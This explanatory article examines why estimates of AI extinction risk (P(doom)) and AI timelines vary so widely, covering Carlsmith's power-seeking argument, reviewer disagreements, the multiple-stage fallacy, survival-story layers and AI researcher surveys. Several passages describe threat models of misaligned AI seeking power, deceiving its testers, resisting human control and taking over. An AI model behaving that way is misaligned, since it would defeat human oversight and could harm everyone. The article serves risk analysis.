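# Estimates of AI extinction risk and AI timelines, and why they differ so widely

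## What P(doom) and AI timelines measure

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He was backing a colleague's resignation post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A kind of estimate that AI researchers had shared among themselves for years thus reached a mass audience.

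P(doom) is the usual name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers and forecasters also publish AI timelines, which give the chance that AI of some stated ability arrives by each future year. Most people who worry about extinction worry about systems that do not exist yet, so their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2046, for example, depends on how likely they think those systems are to arrive by then.

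Estimates of both P(doom) and AI timelines vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists P(doom) figures from under 0.01% to over 95%, and arrival dates from 2027 to 2047 for AI that could automate all human labour. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Which catastrophe

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. These outcomes are not equally likely, and one can happen without the others.

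Extinction is the narrowest definition of doom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain how the last scattered populations would die, including those who depend least on modern infrastructure, and this is hard to explain even with nuclear war. Scientific American argued that if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would still probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species. Forecasting questions often use a slightly looser definition. A 2022 tournament on existential risk counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*.

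The same tournament asked separately about a "catastrophe", meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Possibly no event in recorded history fits that definition. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. Such a catastrophe would still be far less severe than extinction, since it could leave more than seven billion people alive. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, reported that the experts' probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was more than three times their probability of extinction.

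An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, need not kill everyone either. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI systems (ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) take over, and the expected death toll at about half of the people then alive. AI systems holding all the power could keep humans alive using a tiny fraction of their resources, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. But the takeover itself might involve mass killing. These estimates are guesses. The post put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about human survival at 85%, while a reader who accepted much of its argument put it at no more than 10–15%. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely would put extinction by that route at 5% using the post's numbers,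 but much closer to 20% using the reader's.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. It could happen through a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe another way, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back, though humans might stay numerous and prosperous throughout.

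Whether human disempowerment counts as doom depends partly on values. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as a separate premise that permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and notes that a reader might question this. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he lets "humanity" include new kinds of moral agents that humans might create. A person who thinks AI successors could build a worthwhile civilisation might therefore consider disempowerment likely but existential catastrophe much less likely.

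Surveys sometimes combine these events in one question. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% doesn't show how much of that probability is for extinction. The survey also used three versions of the question: one with no deadline, one with a limit of 100 years, and one that counted only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

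That last restriction, on the cause, can matter as much as the event. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay for a 2023 contest, estimates about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI, if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The estimate rises to about 12% when it includes every catastrophe related to such AI, even those where AI worsens some other danger. The two figures differ only in which causes they count.

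### What a timeline forecasts

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. A forecaster might give 10% to arrival by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, and leave the remaining 20% for later dates or never. People usually give only the 50% year, here 2040, which leaves out important information. Another forecaster with the same 50% year might give 30% to arrival by 2030, and would have much more reason to worry about the next few years.

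The level of AI being forecast matters at least as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but the exact test varies by study. For an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) described AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Growiec and Prettner use "transformative AI" for systems that do every economically valuable task better than humans, which they consider a somewhat higher bar than AGI. Because these definitions differ, a person can believe, as some researchers do, that AGI already exists but its large economic effects are still to come.

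Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a much higher bar than AGI. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from one to the other. Those who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, often expect the gap to be short. But in a 2014 expert survey cited by McAleese (2022) in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty. The same person could therefore consistently forecast AGI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2055.

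### Median and mean

Studies that collect many answers generally summarize them with the median, the mean or both, and for P(doom) these two figures can be far apart. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are.

Suppose nine people give 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 18%, higher than seven of the nine answers. Because probabilities can't go below zero, an answer can be at most five points below this median but as much as 95 points above it, so a few high answers can raise the mean far more than low answers can lower it. If one of the people at 1% switched to one in a million, the mean would fall by only about a tenth of a point, although that person would now think the danger ten thousand times smaller.

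The median describes a typical respondent but hides the worried minority who give high estimates. The mean reflects their estimates, but it can depend heavily on two or three people. A gap between one study's median and another's mean is therefore not enough to show that the two groups disagree.

The mean has a further problem when used for timelines, because anyone who gives some probability to AI never reaching the milestone has no mean arrival year. This is one reason forecasters prefer the year by which they think arrival is 50% likely.

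### How the two numbers combine

A timeline gives the chance that the stated AI arrives. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that it does. The risk by a deadline $T$ joins them:

$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T)=\sum_{t \le T} P(\text{arrival in year } t)\times P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{arrival in year } t)$$

The total risk is the sum, over each year up to the deadline, of the chance of arrival in that year multiplied by the risk if arrival comes then. That conditional risk also depends on the deadline, because it counts only disasters that happen by then. If someone expects superintelligence in 2045 and disaster ten years later, that scenario adds nothing to their estimate of the risk by 2046, however likely they think the disaster is.

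The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI below the stated level. Growiec and Prettner likewise set AI's existential risk to zero if transformative AI does not arrive. Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to doubt this simplification, which is that more limited systems can also be hard to control when people deploy them at scale or connect them to important decisions. If they are right, the formula needs another term for catastrophes that AI causes without reaching the stated level.

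Suppose two hypothetical forecasters consider the same event, the same kind of AI and the same deadline of 2046. The worried one gives a 90% chance that the AI arrives by then and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes an overall risk of 0.90 × 0.30, or 27%. The sceptic gives 30% and 2%, which makes 0.6%. The worried forecaster's figure is 45 times the sceptic's because they differ by a factor of 3 on timelines (90% against 30%) and a factor of 15 on conditional risk (30% against 2%).

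Agreeing on the conditional risk would narrow the gap more than agreeing on the timeline. If the sceptic accepted only the worried forecaster's timeline, the sceptic's estimate would rise to just 1.8%, and the two estimates would still differ 15-fold. If the sceptic instead accepted only the worried forecaster's conditional risk, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 9%.

To find a group's median total risk, one has to multiply each forecaster's two probabilities before taking the median. Multiplying the group's medians can give a different answer. If a third forecaster gives 60% to arrival and 1% to catastrophe after it, that forecaster's total is again 0.6%. The median chance of arrival is then 60% and the median conditional risk is 2%, which multiply to 1.2%. But the median of the three totals is 0.6%, half as much. Their mean is 9.4%, nearly all of it from one person.

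The example also assumed that conditional risk stays the same whenever the AI arrives. Many people think earlier arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. That gives a risk of 41% for arrival in 2031 and 26% for arrival in 2046, though McAleese called the numbers very uncertain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also assumes that the chance of a failed launch declines gradually as safety work advances. Later arrival could instead be more dangerous if there is a war, or if spare computing power builds up and lets AI improve abruptly.

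Suppose a forecaster does hold that view, and puts the risk at 30% for arrival by 2031 and 10% for arrival later:

| Arrival of superintelligence | Chance of arrival then | Risk given arrival then | Adds to the risk by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 2032–2046 | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| After 2046, or never | 20% | not needed | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

The forecaster's P(doom) by 2046 is 16%. It would rise to 24% if the entire 80% chance of arrival fell in the years up to 2031, and drop to 8% if it all fell in 2032–2046. The chance of superintelligence by 2046 is 80% in every case, so that figure alone does not show how much the timeline contributes to P(doom). A clean split into 3-fold and 15-fold factors is therefore possible only when conditional risk does not depend on the arrival date. When it does, changing the timeline changes both factors.

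Most people who state a P(doom) give one number and have not done this calculation. The review *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for doing it. Each person's figure depends on their own sense of timelines, the difficulty of alignment, governance and much else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such figures himself, told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling".

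People with quite different beliefs can give the same P(doom). Growiec and Prettner knew of no study that had asked experts to estimate the separate components of their model, so they used illustrative values. One set has a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 37.5% risk of doom if it does. Another has transformative AI certain to arrive and a 19.5% risk of doom. Both give a P(doom) of roughly 20%, but a delay in AI progress would be good evidence against the second set of beliefs and hardly any against the first.

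A few funders have estimated the chance of AGI separately from the risk it would pose. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070, at 15%. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and leads to such a catastrophe, but this assumes that AGI arriving by 2043 is exactly as dangerous as AGI arriving by 2070. The 3% also includes catastrophes that happen after 2043.

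## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Joseph Carlsmith split the risk into more parts than those funders did. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, examines one route to existential catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humans permanently lose control. He divided this route into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

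The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. An APS system doesn't have to outperform humans at everything, so the definition is less demanding than that of superintelligence.

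| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far | Reviewers' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% |
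| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | under 1% to 95% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% |

Carlsmith's lowest figures are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. He also expects testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the systems manage to deceive their testers. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of disempowering everyone. Still, a world that has already let things go that wrong might well fail to recover.

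Only the first premise is a timeline. It corresponds to the chance of arrival in the formula above, but it covers only whether people could build APS systems by 2070. Whether they would have reason to is the second premise. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is Carlsmith's conditional risk. Someone who accepts those five numbers but is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, or already are, would therefore get about 8%. Shorter timelines alone can't make his estimate high, but they could do so indirectly, since his 40% for the third premise partly reflects the decades that researchers might have to work on the problem.

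Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%, without giving new figures for each premise.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report, and by July 2023 it had published probabilities from twelve of them. Their totals for doom by 2070 ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI risk. The median was a little under 3% and the mean about 17%. The twelve weren't a random sample of any population, so these averages say little about what experts in general believe.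 The individual answers are more useful, because they show where each person parts ways with Carlsmith. (The ranges in the table leave out Soares, who answered a shorter version of the argument, and one anonymous answer to the sixth premise that may rest on a misreading.)

The reviewers differed most on the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, and the fifth, about whether the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Thorstad gave these premises probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power to achieve their other goals, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave them 75% and 95%. He thought there were many ways the world could get no useful warning, and he expected it to respond poorly if it got one. Their probabilities for the timelines premise were close, at 75%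 and 77%, but Kokotajlo's total of 65% is about three million times Thorstad's.

For other pairs, the timeline explains nearly all of the difference. The philosophers David Wallace and Ben Levinstein gave totals of 2% and 12%. Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 10%, and Levinstein put it at 75%. Their estimates of the risk if such systems are feasible were almost the same, about 17% for Wallace and 15% for Levinstein, although Wallace gave no number for the sixth premise.

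Across the whole group, though, a short timeline did not reliably go with a high estimate of risk. The six reviewers who put the first premise at 75% or more include the two with the highest totals and the two with the lowest.

### How small differences compound

If one forecaster gives each of six steps an 80% chance, the product is 26%. If another gives each step a 50% chance, the product is 1.6%. Neither estimate is extreme for a single step, and the two differ by a factor of only 1.6, but over six steps that difference compounds to a factor of almost 17.

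Small changes to several premises could have produced Carlsmith's own revision. If he had raised the probabilities of his first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and left the last at 95%, his total would have doubled from 5.1% to 10.4%. None of these changes is larger than 12 percentage points, and most readers would struggle to say what evidence justifies 46% rather than 40%.

Changing a low probability also affects the total more than changing a high one by the same number of points. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising one from 85% to 95% multiplies it by about 1.12. So arguments about Carlsmith's total tend to focus on alignment and disempowerment, where his figures are lowest, and hardly ever on the sixth premise.

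All of this arithmetic works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A)\times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

On Carlsmith's numbers, there is a 14% overall chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, if the damage can come about only through the first three premises. That figure already includes his doubts about whether APS systems will be feasible, wanted and hard to align. Multiplying it by the 21% chance that all three premises hold would count those doubts twice and give just under 3%. Using overall chances in this way at all six steps would give 0.0026%, nearly 2,000 times too low.

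Usually the mistake is that a forecaster knows the fourth probability should assume the first three steps have happened, but still pictures the world as it looks today. If alignment turned out to be very hard, and companies found misaligned systems attractive anyway, much else about the world would probably be different too, such as how careful those companies were. The forecaster has to imagine that world before choosing the next probability.

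### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed the first four, this method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used the case in 2016 to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

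He described three errors. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier ones happened, or they adjust for this far too little, because it's hard to imagine how much four surprises in a row would have changed their minds. They forget that the outcome may be reachable by routes that skip some of the stages. They also avoid very high or low probabilities, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by listing more stages. The markets' 74% implied probabilities of roughly 90% and 80% for the two remaining stages, which would have sounded overconfident from a pundit.

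One surprising nomination is weak evidence against a whole method, and Yudkowsky conceded that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. In the same post, he had more harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. It seems fairer to check each estimate for the three errors than to reject every estimate with several steps.

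Carlsmith had checked for them. He accepted that his figure was a lower bound for the catastrophe he was studying, since people might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity, and he thought this deserved an extra percentage point or two. To test whether the number of premises mattered, he also rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again come to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent across the versions. His better reply, which he repeated in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, is that refusing to split a claim can also mislead by hiding how many separate things must be true. Someone who gives a P(doom) of 30% may never have noticed that it depends on six of them.

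Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65% and named the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his concerns.

Soares raised the same concern in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but it can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, because both men gave numbers for the same three-premise version:

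| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he had given his numbers quickly and without fully allowing for the fallacy. But he agreed that a gap this large had to come from different beliefs about AI itself. Their different timelines explain little of the gap. Carlsmith's total would rise to only 6% if he adopted Soares's timeline, but to 59% if he kept his own timeline and adopted Soares's other two numbers.

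Much of the difference comes from how suddenly they expect AI to become dangerous. Soares expects AI's abilities to jump as the quality of its thinking improves, and says he could do far more with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers than with a million hours from six-year-olds. On this view, an AI system could go from earning money on the stock market to being able to kill everyone with few warnings in between. Carlsmith found the example fairly convincing but pointed out that many technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years more. If he is right, people will probably see smaller failures first and have a chance to correct them.

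Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, also thought Carlsmith had set up the argument the wrong way round. They preferred to ask what humanity needs to get right, and Soares thought survival required several things to all go well. Under that approach, each additional requirement makes doom more likely instead of less.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of separate ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, when the right figure is 1%. The chance that at least one happens comes out at 40%, when it should be just under 10%. Someone who hesitates to go below 5% for anything can therefore reach a high P(doom) by adding more scenarios to the list.

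### Multiplying the chances that survival fails

One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and that this was a lot of confidence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), put optimists in the position of having to justify that confidence. The three philosophers ask how humanity might survive, and they describe four ways, which they treat as layers of protection. Any one of them would be enough:

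- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see a serious difficulty with each. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against a technical plateau. A ban would have to hold worldwide, even though every country and company would have a reason to break it. AI systems may compete with humans for resources and resist human control. Even with oversight, a small risk from each new system adds up over a long enough time.

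To get P(doom), they multiply the chances that each layer fails, again assuming that the previous ones have failed. They compare the results for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
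| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

For the moderate optimist, each layer has a 50% chance of failing, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is about 6%. The pessimist thinks each is 90% likely to fail, which gives 66%. The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, where the strong optimist's figure is only about three times the pessimist's.)

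Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties make strong optimism unreasonable, and they conclude that P(doom) is at least 5%. In their example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still accept a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep P(doom) below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work.

These figures cover the next few thousand years, a much longer period than Carlsmith's, so a technical plateau means that science never produces such AI in that time. A sceptic who gives superintelligence only a 30% chance by 2046 might still think it almost certain by the year 4000. That sceptic would give the first layer much less than the moderate optimist's 50%, and could have a high long-run P(doom) alongside a low one for 2046. The event also differs from Carlsmith's. The paper counts extinction,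 a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems taking political control while leaving people free in their personal lives.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four layers may not cover every way of surviving. For instance, there might be many powerful AI systems, most of them misaligned, with the others stopping any one that tried to take over. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, general alignment or human oversight. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimate of P(doom) too high. Dung thinks adding a fifth category for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

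In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound and were willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth layer, but they doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list is incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on it. The strength of this argument depends on how well people understand the subject, and they have less experience to draw on with AI than with parties, since nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. A missed layer with a 10% chance of working would lower P(doom) by only a tenth, while one with a 50% chance would halve it.

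The errors that Yudkowsky described can instead make this method's estimate of P(doom) too low. P(doom) is still a product of several steps, so someone who gives every layer a middling chance of working will get a lower figure with each layer added. The layers may also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to oversee as well as harder to align. If the moderate optimist overlooked this, and oversight really had a 30% chance of working once alignment had failed, their P(doom) should be almost 9% rather than 6%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) likewise argues that people with no view either way about the layers should arrive at a higher P(doom) than they might first expect, because of how the layers relate to each other.

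Dung proposed using the two methods together. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it leaves out some ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, while survival stories give an upper bound. If one person's lower bound is above their upper bound for the same event and deadline, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's figure of over 10% and the moderate optimist's 6% can't be compared this way, because the first is for disempowerment by 2070 and the second is for a narrower set of outcomes over thousands of years. The bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. With the same three premises, Carlsmith's lower bound was 5% and Soares's was 77%.

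## Surveys of published AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks people who have recently published in leading AI venues when they expect machines to outperform humans, and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, the questions have stayed almost identical, so answers from different years are comparable.

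Most of the commonly quoted figures come from the 2023 survey and are now out of date. Respondents answered in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch and before reasoning models existed. The 2024 survey would provide slightly more recent figures. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk's (2025) forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that its results should be out soon. Her *FAQ*, written some months later, still lists them as "coming soon".

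### The 2023 design

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, trying to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders to people who hadn't answered. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey, which used only NeurIPS and ICML, had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%.

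Each respondent received a random subset of the survey's topics and, for some topics, one of several wordings chosen at random. This left some questions with only about 650 answers, but it made it possible to detect framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded. If two random groups give clearly different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

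At least 90% of the people who saw each standard question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Some critics wrongly concluded from the smaller number of responses to the extinction questions that many people had skipped them.

### When machines would outperform humans

The main timeline question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a harder test than most definitions of AGI but an easier one than superintelligence, because machines could pass it by being only slightly better than humans. A smaller group of respondents instead forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

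| Survey | 50% year for every task | 50% year for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. They should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The dates for a 10% chance were closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

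*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper that reports the survey, offers several possible explanations without choosing among them. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. The occupations group also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers first, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The survey produced two answers to almost the same question, and the often-quoted date of 2047 is only one of them.

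The forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The extra venues don't seem to explain this, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that authors from the two original conferences held much the same views as the other respondents. Forecasts for 32 particular abilities, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers already expected most of these abilities within ten years, which left less room for change. Even so, a year of dramatic AI news seems to have changed their general outlook far more than their expectations about particular abilities.

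### How one set of answers can give several dates

Each respondent answered one of two versions of the timing question. In the fixed-probabilities version, they said how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same curve in either version.

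The half of the sample given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, 17 years away, while the half given fixed years reached 50% only in 2057, 34 years away. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and her co-authors didn't know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047.

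To turn these answers into a single date, the analyst still has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

Curve fitting matters most for respondents who expect a long wait. Suppose someone gives high-level machine intelligence a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. The analyst has to extend a curve beyond these answers to estimate when the chance reaches 50%. A gamma curve, which AI Impacts used, and a lognormal curve, another common choice, can each match all three answers to within about one percentage point. But the gamma curve reaches 50% after about 120 years and the lognormal curve after about 150. Both curves eventually approach 100%, so neither can represent someone who thinks high-level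 machine intelligence may never arrive.

To combine the curves, AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%. That can differ from the 50% year of a typical respondent, as three hypothetical forecasters show:

| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2055 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 75% | 88% | 2035 |
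| Forecaster B | 25% | 50% | 65% | 2045 |
| Forecaster C | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2150 |
| Average | 25% | 42% | 52% | about 2053 |

The median of the three 50% years is 2045, but the average curve doesn't reach 50% until about 2053 because forecaster C's probabilities are so low. An analyst could defend either date, but neither shows that C expects to wait more than a century longer than the other two.

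The published margin of error doesn't measure this disagreement either. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, even though their forecasts had not converged.

The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, and a 60% chance within thirty years. AI that capable is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. In the combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence had just under a 50% chance of arriving by 2046. Superintelligence would arrive at the same time or later, so the 2023 answers together put its chance of arriving by 2046 at well under 50%.

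### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly every respondent answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. For one, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question was about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The basic version covered such outcomes caused by "future AI advances", while a second version covered only those caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

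| Question (October 2023) | Assumes the AI arrives | Deadline | Median | Gave 10% or more | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | Yes | None | 5% | 38% | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | No | None | 5% | 47% | 1,321 |
| The same, from inability to control AI | No | None | 10% | 51% | 661 |
| The same, from AI advances | No | 100 years | 5% | 41% | 655 |

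Only the "extremely bad" question measures conditional risk. Its mean was 9%, nearly twice the median.

The median probability that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for AI causing either outcome in any way. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a specific cause apparently made the catastrophe easier to imagine. This framing effect doubles the median estimate, though it is much smaller than the one for timelines.

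Adding the 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. Perhaps most respondents who fear such a catastrophe expect it within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit.

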